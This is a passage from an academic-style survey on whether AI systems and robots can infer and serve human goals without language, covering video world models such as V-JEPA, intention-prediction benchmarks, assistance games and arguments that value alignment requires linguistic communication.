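ToMnet also passed a kind of false-belief task, which tests whether an observer expects someone to act on a belief that is untrue. The agents in this version could see only the squares around them, while ToMnet received the whole grid as input. An agent saw its favourite object but had to go somewhere else first, and in the meantime the objects sometimes changed places. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head back to the object's old position, even when its training had included no swaps. ToMnet may not need a concept of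 belief to do this, because a network that had learnt that distant events seldom alter an agent's next step would make much the same prediction.

The set-up made the observer's task easier. ToMnet received the exact position of everything on the grid, so it never had to find an agent in an image. Its test agents were also programs of the same few types as its training agents, whereas Anna doesn't belong to a large population of bakers who differ mainly in their favourite object. To make ToMnet report an agent's beliefs explicitly, the researchers had to train it on beliefs that the agents reported at every step. They doubted that this would scale, because people's beliefs are much less accessible. The obvious way to get such reports from people is to ask them, which would bring language back in. Despite these limits, *ToMCAT* (2025) reuses ToMnet's three parts to model the members of a team.

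### How V-JEPA learns without text

Real film is much harder than a grid, because most of what changes from frame to frame has nothing to do with anybody's goal. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, deals with this by predicting a summary of the film instead of the film itself. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the training, which runs as follows:

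1. The program takes a clip of up to three seconds, sampled as 16 frames, and cuts it into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep.
2. It hides large regions of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
3. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as a representation.
4. A second encoder does the same for the complete clip. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights.
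5. A third network, the predictor, uses the representation of the visible part to predict what the second encoder produced for the hidden part.

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce this error:

error = ‖ p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part) ‖₁

Here f is the encoder, f̄ its slowly moving copy and p the predictor. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. A network that had to predict pixels would use much of its capacity on details like the exact pattern of a carpet. V-JEPA can leave such details out of its representation and keep what it can predict, such as the presence of a ball and the direction it is rolling.

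V-JEPA learns without text or labels, but people still influence what it learns by choosing the videos. The usual training set combines clips of 710 activities, such as ironing, with clips of simple acts, such as throwing something, and about 15 years of instructional video. People made much of this material to show an action clearly, which Anna isn't trying to do when she is alone in her kitchen.

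### Prediction error as surprise

Psychologists test what infants expect by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, and measuring whether they look longer at the impossible one. Garrido and colleagues adapted the method. They give V-JEPA the first frames of a video, let it predict the representation of the frames that follow, and compare the prediction with what the encoder produces from the real frames:

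surprise at time *t* = ‖ p(f(C frames from *t*)) − f̄(the next M frames) ‖₁

C is the number of frames the model receives, and M is the number it predicts. If a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, the error should be higher than when the ball is still there.

V-JEPA gave the impossible video the higher score 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys, a set of simulated videos in such pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did so 66 per cent of the time on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel, two other sets. These are best-case results because the researchers chose the most favourable value of C for each physical property, though a fixed value lowered V-JEPA's accuracy only slightly. Untrained networks and two multimodal language models of the time scored near chance. V-JEPA did well on whether objects continue to exist when hidden, though it was given no rule that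 they do. On solidity and collisions, a version of the model did no better than untrained networks. A version trained on only 128 hours of film still got more than 70 per cent of pairs right for every property in IntPhys.

### Infant-scale video and the reply from scale

Infants know before they are a year old that hidden objects still exist. By then they have seen far less than all the video on the internet, so the kind of video a model learns from may matter more than the amount. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this by training V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then compared the trained model with others on IntPhys2, a harder test with moving cameras, shadows and natural obstructions.

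| Model | Training film | Hours of film | Accuracy on IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 472 | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | SAYCam | 472 | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos | 128 | 0.54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video | over a million | 0.52 |
| People | – | – | 0.96 |

Chance performance is 0.50. Su and colleagues conclude that more video, or video closer to what children see, may not be enough. Children also move around and push things, and the researchers suspect that data about an infant's own actions would help.

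Supporters of scale can answer that 472 hours is very little video. It is about 40 days at twelve waking hours a day, split between three children, and Su and colleagues accept that SAYCam is far smaller than what a child sees. This is a fair defence of training on video that resembles a child's experience, which nobody has tried in the right quantity. But it gives little support to scale in general, because V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than two thousand times as much video and still scored 0.52. Garrido and colleagues had also found that the amount of instructional video made little difference to their results on the easier test.

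Another possibility is that prediction error is a poor measure of what these models have learned. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the ball either stopped at platform height, which is possible only on the platform, or kept falling, which is possible only through the gap. The model's error was higher on average for stopping in both cases, so it depended on the motion rather than on whether the event was possible. A single threshold for calling an event impossible wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible ones. In a separate test on other videos, repeating one still frame produced more error than the original moving clip.

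Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, looked at where in the picture the error arises. They trained V-JEPA on BabyView, another collection of film from children's head cameras. Early in training, the error over the whole picture and the error at the site of the impossible event led to different choices on 28.7 per cent of pairs. By the end of training the choices matched on about 89 per cent, but a model can evidently choose the right video because of something happening elsewhere in the frame.

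### From physics to goals

Nobody appears to have published a similar test of V-JEPA on goals rather than physics. Researchers could easily design one by showing the model videos of Anna reaching several times for the sugar, which stands to the left of the salt, and then videos in which the two jars are swapped. If the model predicts that she will pursue the sugar, its error should be higher when she reaches left and takes the salt than when she reaches right and takes the sugar.

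There are reasons to doubt that V-JEPA would pass. It typically processes three or four seconds of video at a time, so the earlier reaches would no longer be in its input when they mattered. The finding about the falling ball suggests that its error might also depend on the path of Anna's hand, regardless of which jar she picked up. Unlike the laws of physics, goals vary from person to person. Anna and her guest want different things, and V-JEPA lacks the separate part that ToMnet had for learning about the individual.

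The closest experiment, in Treger and Ullman's *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), used scenes drawn with icons, each containing an actor and two objects. The actor approaches one object, the objects swap places, and a network has to predict whether the actor will now go left or right. Living actors follow the object to its new position, while lifeless ones, such as a suitcase, repeat their earlier path. One network had to discover this difference, while another received the label "animate" or "inanimate" with each actor but no information about what the label implied.

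With 320 training examples, the network with the label reached perfect accuracy and the network without it reached about 80 per cent. With 1,280 examples, the unlabelled network reached 87 per cent. In a longer version of the task with new actors, it managed 65 per cent, while the labelled network was again perfect. Treger and Ullman take this as support for teaching networks the concepts that infants acquire early. However, the label contains much of the answer, because the researchers designed the data so that the label determines which rule applies, and they supplied it for the new actors as well. A believer in scale could also point out that the unlabelled network improved with more data, and that 1,280 sequences of icons are a tiny sample next to a million hours of film.

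### Predicting what a person will do next

Learned models already make useful predictions about people if someone has labelled examples for them. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 is a collection of video from cameras that people wore in their kitchens. In its yearly contest, a program receives a clip that ends before an action begins and has to predict the action as a verb and a noun, such as "open cupboard". Chu, Zhang and colleagues (*JFAA*, 2026) won the 2026 contest using V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the model. They left the video model unchanged and trained only a small add-on, called a probe, to convert the model's representations of the present and the predicted future into verbs, nouns and actions.

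*TAP-JEPA* (Wang and Xu, 2026) came second with a very similar design, scoring 27.91 per cent, 0.04 points behind the winner. The score is how often the true action was among the program's five best guesses, calculated for each kind of action and then averaged. By this measure, all five guesses were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time.

Only the probe learned from human labels, which gave a verb and a noun for each action in the training film. The labels describe actions, not goals, so "open cupboard" would be a correct prediction for Anna whatever her reason for opening it.

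Models are improving at a related task, in which they must locate and name the object a person will touch next, name the action and predict how soon contact will come. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) reports a score of 7.81 out of 100 for VANE, a model that learns by predicting the representation of the next frame. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 6.75 and V-JEPA 2 scored 6.02. Both this task and the contest use first-person film, which largely shows what the wearer is facing. A household robot has to watch from across the room, where, as Liu and colleagues point out, bodies and furniture block the view and details are hard to see.

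Driverless cars face the narrower problem of predicting whether a person at the kerb is about to step into the road. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) describes a model that observes a pedestrian for about half a second and predicts whether they will cross one to two seconds later. Its two datasets, JAAD and PIE, are the most popular in the field, but results on PIE may not generalise well because all its footage was filmed in Toronto in clear weather.

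Labels play a larger part here than in the kitchen contest. According to *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026), JAAD supplies a box around each pedestrian, a label for crossing behaviour, and details such as traffic-light states. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) replaces raw video with numbers that describe the pedestrian's behaviour and position, the surroundings and the car's motion. Researchers call the task "crossing intention prediction", but a label for crossing behaviour records what somebody did. A woman who means to cross but stays put because she sees a lorry would count as not crossing. That label is useful for deciding when a car should brake, but it doesn't record what she wanted.

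### Robots that learn from film of people

Video of people can also teach a robot how actions change the world. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from a million hours of internet video by filling in hidden parts, as V-JEPA does. The researchers then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on a small amount of robot video, along with the actions the robots took. This predictor takes the current scene and a possible action and predicts the representation of the next frame. A robot can use it to predict the results of different action sequences, carry out the start of the most promising one, and then look and plan again.

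Neither stage of this training needs text, which is used only when engineers connect the video model to a language model so that it can answer questions. But the robot doesn't learn its task from the video. Somebody has to choose a target for this kind of planner, such as a picture of the finished state. The robot can use what it learned from the million hours of video to predict what will happen if it pushes the bowl, but not to work out that Anna wants the bowl moved.

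### Why intention recognisers contain language models

Most of the programs that researchers presented in 2026 as recognising intentions from video contain a language model. IntentVLM uses two copies of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, one to list plausible goals and the other to choose among them. Rahimi and colleagues adapted both copies with a dataset that pairs each video with a written question and five written answers, one of them marked correct. The "video-only" in *Video-Only ToM* (2026) describes the evidence, but the system still gives a language model a written question about a person's future goal.

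HINT-Plan, the household robot planner, depends even more heavily on a language model. The model, GPT-5.6-Sol, receives the images, the written task, and a map of the rooms and their contents. It describes what the person has been doing, reasons about what is likely to follow, and lists the facts that will be true once the person has finished. An ordinary planning program then works from that list. Liu and colleagues say they didn't train a model for this because there is a lack of video, shot from an observer's position, that pairs people's intentions with goals in a form a planner can use.

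So the language model makes up for missing data. It supplies candidate goals, which the first view also lacked, and knowledge of what people usually do. The second view expected video to provide both. Rahimi and colleagues list a baseline called Blind GPT, which answers the questions in their test without the video. It gets 52 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five answers. IntentVLM reaches 85 per cent, so the video matters a great deal, but much of the apparent ability to read intentions from video comes from knowing which answers are plausible.

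HINT-Plan also does better with a stronger model. In simulated homes, it recovered the person's full goal in 64 per cent of trials with GPT-5.6-Sol and in 44 to 54 per cent with four weaker models. The stronger model may be better at visual perception, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from text. General knowledge also doesn't always help. In one scenario, the robot sees a person carry a single item from the table to the sink and has to infer which other item will follow. The whole system succeeded only about a quarter of the time in this and a similar tidying task.

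These designs rely on a model trained on text about what people do, which is currently the practical way to get from video to a named goal, but they don't show that it is the only way. The tests use questions and answers in words, which favours systems that use language, and ready-made vision-language models are easy to adapt. To show that goals can be learned directly from video, researchers would have to take a model trained only on silent video and find that its representations already distinguish Anna baking from Anna lending eggs. They would need labels to check the result, but could keep them out of the training.

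## Third view: people can show a machine what they want without words

According to the third view, the first two are wrong to model Anna as baking exactly as she would in an empty house, leaving the robot to work out why, because she knows that the robot is there to help and will act to inform it. If the sugar has run out, she can hold the tin upside down in front of the camera. This doesn't help her bake the cake, so an observer who assumes that all her actions serve the cake can only explain it as carelessness. Knowing that she wants to be understood gives the observer a much better explanation, which is that she is showing the robot that the tin is empty.

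The case for this view is that Anna has a reason to clear up whatever the robot might get wrong, because the help she gets depends on what it believes. She can deliberately choose an action that separates two possible goals, so the robot doesn't have to wait until she happens to take one, as a passive observer would. She can also watch the robot and put the bowl back if it fetches the wrong one.

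### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game with two players, a human (or principal) and a robot. Most researchers now call it an assistance game. Formally, it is a list of components:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
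- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of things the human might want, and θ is what she actually wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which both players receive.
- P₀ is the prior over starting states and values of θ.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Only the human sees θ. Both players know the prior, and each sees what the other does. They succeed to the extent that they make this sum large on average:

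Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)

The shared reward keeps the robot from adopting Anna's wants as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot aims for Anna to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. The shared reward also gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the rules of the game don't require either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally by considering only the present state and the robot's current probabilities for θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though still hard.

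### Why the best demonstration can be inefficient

In their small example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Her most efficient action is to make two staples. But a robot that assumes she is simply pleasing herself will conclude that θ could be anything below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it will conclude that she likes them equally.

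| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The better demonstration is slightly misleading about her taste, since she doesn't like the two equally, but it gets her more of what she wants.

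### Showing versus doing

People do change their behaviour in this way when they have a learner in mind. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), modelled a demonstrator who chooses a path *j* according to how well it would reveal the reward function R to an observer:

P(show path *j* | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | *j*)^α

The observer in this formula is an ordinary inverse planner who assumes the demonstrator is not teaching. The parameter α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours the most revealing path.

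In the first experiment, 59 people moved a marker across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their path. Several routes were equally short, but some revealed the goal sooner than others. Over three trials for each of two goals, people whose bonus depended on a partner took the more revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those rewarded for reaching the goal.

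In the second experiment, with 58 people, there was more to teach. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took points away, which made eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes moved in loops. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for those only doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which doesn't account for teaching, recovered the true rewards better from the paths of people who were showing the task.

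Human observers benefit as well. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants saw one of the recorded paths and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 50 per cent higher when the path came from someone who was demonstrating. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by only about 14 per cent. Most of the gain came from what the demonstrator did rather than from observers knowing it was a demonstration.

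The experiment relied partly on a briefing in words, which Anna's robot would not have. Written instructions explained the game to the demonstrators and asked them to show, and the observers knew that each colour was either safe or dangerous. The observers only had to work out from the paths which of eight possibilities was true.

### A helper in Minecraft

Until recently, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a version of Minecraft, the block-building video game, a person builds a house in a space 11 cells long, 10 wide and 10 high, where each cell holds one of ten materials, including air. She sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant can't see it and receives no messages. At each step, both players can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. Both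 gain a point when placing or breaking a block brings the building closer to the blueprint, and lose one when it takes the building further away.

The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Because the assistant didn't know the goal, it placed most blocks wrongly early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with an improved reward signal and other adjustments, the best version built only 7 per cent of the house.

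The method that worked, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action:

1. A neural network with a memory takes in everything both players have done so far.
2. For every cell, the network outputs the probability of each material in the finished house. These probabilities are the assistant's guess about the goal, and they change as the person builds.
3. The network also predicts the person's next action.
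4. A search program tries out possible sequences of moves in simulation, as AlphaZero does for chess and Go. It draws the person's moves from the predictions in step 3 and scores blocks by the probabilities in step 2.
5. The assistant chooses its move from the results of the search.

In training, the researchers know the real blueprint, so they can correct the network's guesses after each game. The assistant then uses the network's probabilities to decide when to hold back. If an empty cell has an 80 per cent chance of being brick, placing a brick there gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40 per cent, it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait. It can dig out the foundations once the person has outlined them, but it needs much more evidence before it adds decorations.

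Inverse planning required someone to list the possible goals. AssistanceZero doesn't need a list because it predicts the goal cell by cell, which lets it handle so many houses. It can still only represent goals that are arrangements of these ten materials in this space.

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a simulated person. They recorded five people over 18 games and compared eight ways of modelling them. Programs that had learned to build as efficiently as possible were poor at predicting real players' moves, and assistants that trained with them did worst. The best simulated person combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. This is evidence against the assumption that people act sensibly, at least as a complete model of someone building a house.

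The researchers then compared three assistants working with this simulated partner on new houses. The first had learned to predict the person's next action and take it for her, rather like autocomplete in a code editor. The second had further training in imitating an expert human helper. The third used AssistanceZero.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
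|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order and without knowing which helper they had. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

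This is the best evidence so far that a machine can help without language in any of its three senses. The person gives the assistant no words, its training involves no text or names, and it produces only moves. However, the assistant receives the exact contents of every cell and the person's latest action as data, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images. The experiment also wasn't designed to measure how much people's efforts to inform the assistant contributed to its success. In training, the assistant adapts to a simulated person with fixed habits, and some of its success may come from acting well while uncertain.

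### Pushes and pointing

Corrections work because the person reacts to something the robot has done. A push is a similar signal. *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a helium balloon with small rotors that has to work out which of several destinations a person has in mind. When somebody pushes it, the program compares its motion over the next five seconds with the motion it would expect on the way to each candidate:

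P(push | destination and route) ∝ exp(κ*c*)

Here *c* is the average agreement in direction, from 1 (same) to −1 (opposite), and κ sets how much a push counts. The rule has the same form as the noisy-choice rule in inverse planning, but the evidence is now an action the person meant for the robot.

Five people each completed 60 trials with eight destinations and could use at most five signals per trial. They got the balloon to the right place 86 per cent of the time when they could combine pushes with the spoken commands "straight", "right", "left" and "back", and 63 per cent of the time with the commands alone. When they could use both, all five ended up pushing first and then using a word to choose between neighbouring destinations. Only the trials with pushes alone were free of language. Nearly half of the successes in those trials took one push, but if that push was ambiguous, the person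 had to walk over to the balloon and try again. The program can also take directions from a pointing hand, but Koley and colleagues did not test this.

*GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that hands people fruit and vegetables, guided mainly by pointing. A person points at a peach, a mango or a carrot, waits for the robot to pick it up, then holds out an open palm. The system finds the joints of the hand in the camera image, draws a skeleton over them, and extends the line of the index finger across the picture. A separate vision-language model writes a short description of the gesture and of what the robot should do, leaving out the object's name. The program that moves the arms receives the marked image and this text.

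| What the program received | Right object identified | Handover completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain images and an instruction | 46.7% | 0% |
| With the hand skeleton | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| With the skeleton and pointing line | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| With all of these and the written description | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The wordless drawn line helped a lot to identify the object, but the robot couldn't use it to work out when to hand the object over. The robot responded to the open palm in 80 per cent of trials with the written description, but in only 23 per cent without it. The person can remain silent throughout, but the system depends on text both in training and while it runs. The line is also drawn on a flat image at a set length, so it can end up between two objects when the hand is far from the table.

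These signals differ a good deal, but a designer can handle them all in much the same way. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a framework called reward-rational learning, which treats demonstrations, feedback and examples as evidence about what a person prefers. The designer still has to specify how likely a person would be to give each signal if they held each possible preference.

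### What a room reveals about past choices

Anna has also left evidence from before the robot arrived. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands in the middle of a room that people cross every day and it is still in one piece, they have probably been walking round it. Their algorithm considers what the people might have done in the past, and asks which preferences make the present room likely:

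P(θ | room) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(past actions | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of past actions that would have left the room as it is now. Suppose there are two equally short ways across the room, and taking one would knock the vase over. If Anna didn't care about the vase, she would take each route half the time, and the vase would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten crossings. If she did care, it would certainly survive. A robot that starts with even odds and finds the vase intact should be more than 99.9 per cent sure that she cares.

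This method can reveal what people avoid, which they rarely demonstrate. But it works only if their past behaviour put the thing at risk. A vase on a high shelf would survive whether or not Anna cared about it, so the robot can't infer from its survival that she does. The robot also has to assume how long people have been using the room and what they could have done there. Three unwashed pans may mean that Anna likes them where they are, or that she was tired. The room is also weaker evidence than a demonstration because she didn't arrange it to inform anybody.

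### Whether the robot should expect to be taught

A robot watching Anna can read her actions literally, as if she were only doing the task, or it can assume that she chose them to teach it. The second reading gives the robot more information, but misleads it if she wasn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that needs to know whether it may cross the grass. It sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes the person is just walking, and that such a person would take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed. Starting from even odds, it becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden. If grass were allowed, a teacher would have walked on it to show this. A robot that expects teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, even though the person may have just been walking to work.

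They proved that the literal robot is the safer choice in any game where both players share a score. Let U be that score, with the human's behaviour given first and the robot's assumption second:

U(teaches, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaches, literal) ≥ U(acts normally, literal) ≥ U(acts normally, expects teaching)

The first inequality holds because expecting teaching is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as acting normally does. The third holds because reading behavior literally is the best response to someone who acts normally. So a literal robot that meets a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching but meets someone who acts normally.

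When Milli and Dragan tested both robots on people's demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, the literal robot did at least as well as the one that expects teaching, even when people were trying to teach. One reason is that people vary. Only 70 per cent of those asked to teach by showing fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of somebody acting normally. But in simulations this variation was too small to explain the whole result, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified. Designing the robot to expect a mixture of teaching and normal behaviour didn't help.

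This is a serious objection to robots that rely on a detailed theory of teaching. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that people should show, because a literal robot also learns more from showing.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what she wants. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes, and have already put one block on top of another. The next block can go on top or at the side if the goal is an L, but it has to go at the side if the goal is the other shape.

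Suppose the robot gives the L a probability of 0.75, but the person wants the other shape and puts her block at the side. Someone building an L would do that half the time, so the literal robot raises the probability of the other shape from 0.25 to only 0.40, and finishes the L. It also finishes the L if she puts her block on top, so she can't stop it. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help. The same happens whenever the other shape starts with a probability below one third.

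A robot that expects to be informed reasons instead that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, since that fits only the L. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough for optimal play in games where both sides can independently match each goal to its own action. They also argue that this reasoning gives people more control, even when those people aren't trying to teach, because the robot responds more strongly to what they do.

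The two results are compatible because Milli and Dragan compare average scores, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether someone with an unusual goal can convey it at all. The drawback of giving people that control is that someone who wants an L and happens to start at the side will get the wrong shape. Which mistake matters more depends on how easily the person can undo it. She can remove a misplaced block in Minecraft, but a kitchen robot may have already cracked the eggs by the time she notices the mistake.

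### Conventions, and gestures that are languages

An open palm can mean "give it to me" or "stop". Gestures like this work only if both sides have learnt the same convention. The mathematics of assistance games obscures this problem, because it finds the best pair of strategies by assuming that the players could coordinate before the game began. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in reality, and leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies.

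Defenders have a good reply for demonstrations in *Communication in Action*, where Ho and colleagues argue that an action, unlike a word, can get its meaning from what it is ordinarily for, without a convention. Turning a tin upside down shows that it has no sugar in it, even without prior agreement, because any sugar would fall out. *Show or Tell?* adds some experimental support. In a teaching game, demonstrations held up better than language when teacher and learner perceived the scene differently, though they were less likely to convey nuanced information.

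Conventions can also develop through use. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents methods for a human and an assistant to learn, over repeated interactions, strategies that fit together almost as well as possible. But the methods prescribe how both of them learn, and Anna may not learn that way.

This reply also brings language back in. Suppose that after a few weeks two taps on the counter mean "fetch the sugar" and three mean "fetch the flour". The taps are now symbols for kinds of request, which is close to Kennington's definition of a word. Sign languages are full languages, with their own vocabularies and grammars. Gestures stay clearly outside language only when Anna can make them understood through the objects in front of her, such as by pointing at a cupboard or putting back the wrong bowl. Such gestures suit requests about things in the room, but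 she would struggle to use them to say that she wants less sugar in future because of her father's diabetes. LaCroix draws a stronger conclusion, that simple signals can align a machine only with simple values.

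## Fourth view: alignment with a principal requires language

Anna would struggle to convey her father's diabetes by gesture, but she could tell another person about it in a few seconds. According to the fourth view, cases like this show that a machine can properly serve someone with complicated wants only if the two of them can communicate in language.

LaCroix (2024) writes in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, "Linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment." He uses "linguistic communication" to mean, roughly, natural language. An AI system's values, in his sense, are its objective function, the formula that the system is trained to maximise or minimise. He made the same claim in a 2022 preprint, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*.

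He doesn't think language is enough for alignment, since people who share a language often fail to align their values. His weaker fallback claim is that language is highly valuable for aligning values.

LaCroix points out that children have human-level intelligence and may not share their parents' values, yet people have always managed to pass on norms and goals to them, largely by talking. He also cites work on human evolution suggesting that language developed together with demanding kinds of cooperation. As a group spreads out in time and space, its members have to report things that happened elsewhere, and people with less in common need a richer vocabulary and grammar. A superintelligent machine would presumably have very little in common with us. LaCroix also cites studies linking children's language to their understanding of other minds. This evidence makes the claim plausible for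 people, but it can't show that the same is true of a machine, which people can train in ways they can't train a child.

### The argument from unequal information

LaCroix's first argument for machines has four steps:

1. The alignment problem is a kind of principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another.
2. Principal-agent problems are at root about unequal information, not conflicting aims.
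3. The more complicated the missing information is, the richer the channel needed to pass it on.
4. Language is a uniquely rich channel, because its parts combine without limit.

The surprising second step is that conflicting aims don't have to cause trouble. Suppose Anna hires a decorator who would rather sleep through the afternoon than work. If she knows everything he knows and can prove it in court, she can write a contract that pays him only if he does exactly what she wants. Economists have proved this for an idealised model.

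Problems can arise even when aims don't conflict. Suppose Anna picks a number, the robot has to guess it, and both get a prize if the guess is right. They have the same goal, but the robot will probably fail because Anna has no way to tell it the number. LaCroix calls this a toy case but says it is less artificial than it looks.

The game also shows why harder problems need richer channels. If there are *n* equally likely numbers and Anna can send one of *k* different signals, where *k* is no larger than *n*, the robot's best chance of guessing right is *k*/*n*. With ten numbers and no way to signal, it has one chance in ten. If Anna can either nod or shake her head, it has two chances in ten. It can be certain only if she has ten different signals.

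However, the two examples involve different kinds of ignorance. Anna may not know what the decorator is doing, whereas the robot doesn't know what Anna wants. Economists mostly study the first kind, in which the agent knows more than the principal about its own behaviour and abilities. A job applicant knows more about his skills than the employer does, and an insured driver knows better than the insurer how carefully he drives. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's 2025 book, doubts that the analogy with AI goes very deep, because an AI system may have no such knowledge of itself, or be unable to use it as a person would.

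Nyrup's review appears to be the closest thing to a published reply. It doesn't address the claim about language, but the point still matters for that claim because the two kinds of ignorance have different remedies. Anna can tell the robot the number, but asking the decorator about his afternoon may not help her, because he can lie. She might learn more from a camera. So the theorem about contracts helps to show that information matters, but only the number game gives any reason to think that words are what's missing. A perception-only system has the robot's kind of ignorance, so the game is the better guide to it.

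LaCroix has since qualified the second step. In a 2026 paper that also covers machines with several principals, he wrote that misaligned objectives can create the problem for AI, even though they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it between humans. People bring their own values to a job, but designers have to write a machine's objective and can't do so completely and correctly.

A defender could say that a badly written objective is another failure to pass on information, since the designers didn't convey what they wanted. That is fair when they have forgotten an exception, but it fits LaCroix's own example of predictive policing less well. The programs are meant to help reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so designers train them on records of past arrests, which reflect where the police have been. A fuller description of the aim wouldn't supply the missing data on crime.

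### What language adds

Language is compositional, which means the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. If Anna and the robot share ten gestures that each stand for one request, she can make ten requests, but if they share ten signs that she can arrange in sequences of three, she can make 1,000. Natural languages also allow phrases inside other phrases, so there is no longest message. Anna can say "use less sugar in anything my father will eat, unless his doctor has changed his tablets", and a listener who has never heard that sentence can work it out from the words. LaCroix concludes that language can convey goals to any degree of detail.

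That is a real advantage, but codes other than natural language have it too. Anna could spell out any whole number in binary with long and short taps. Binary is compositional and works in the number game however large the number is. LaCroix could count any such code as language, which would make his claim easier to defend, but he would then come close to saying that complicated information requires a channel that can carry it.

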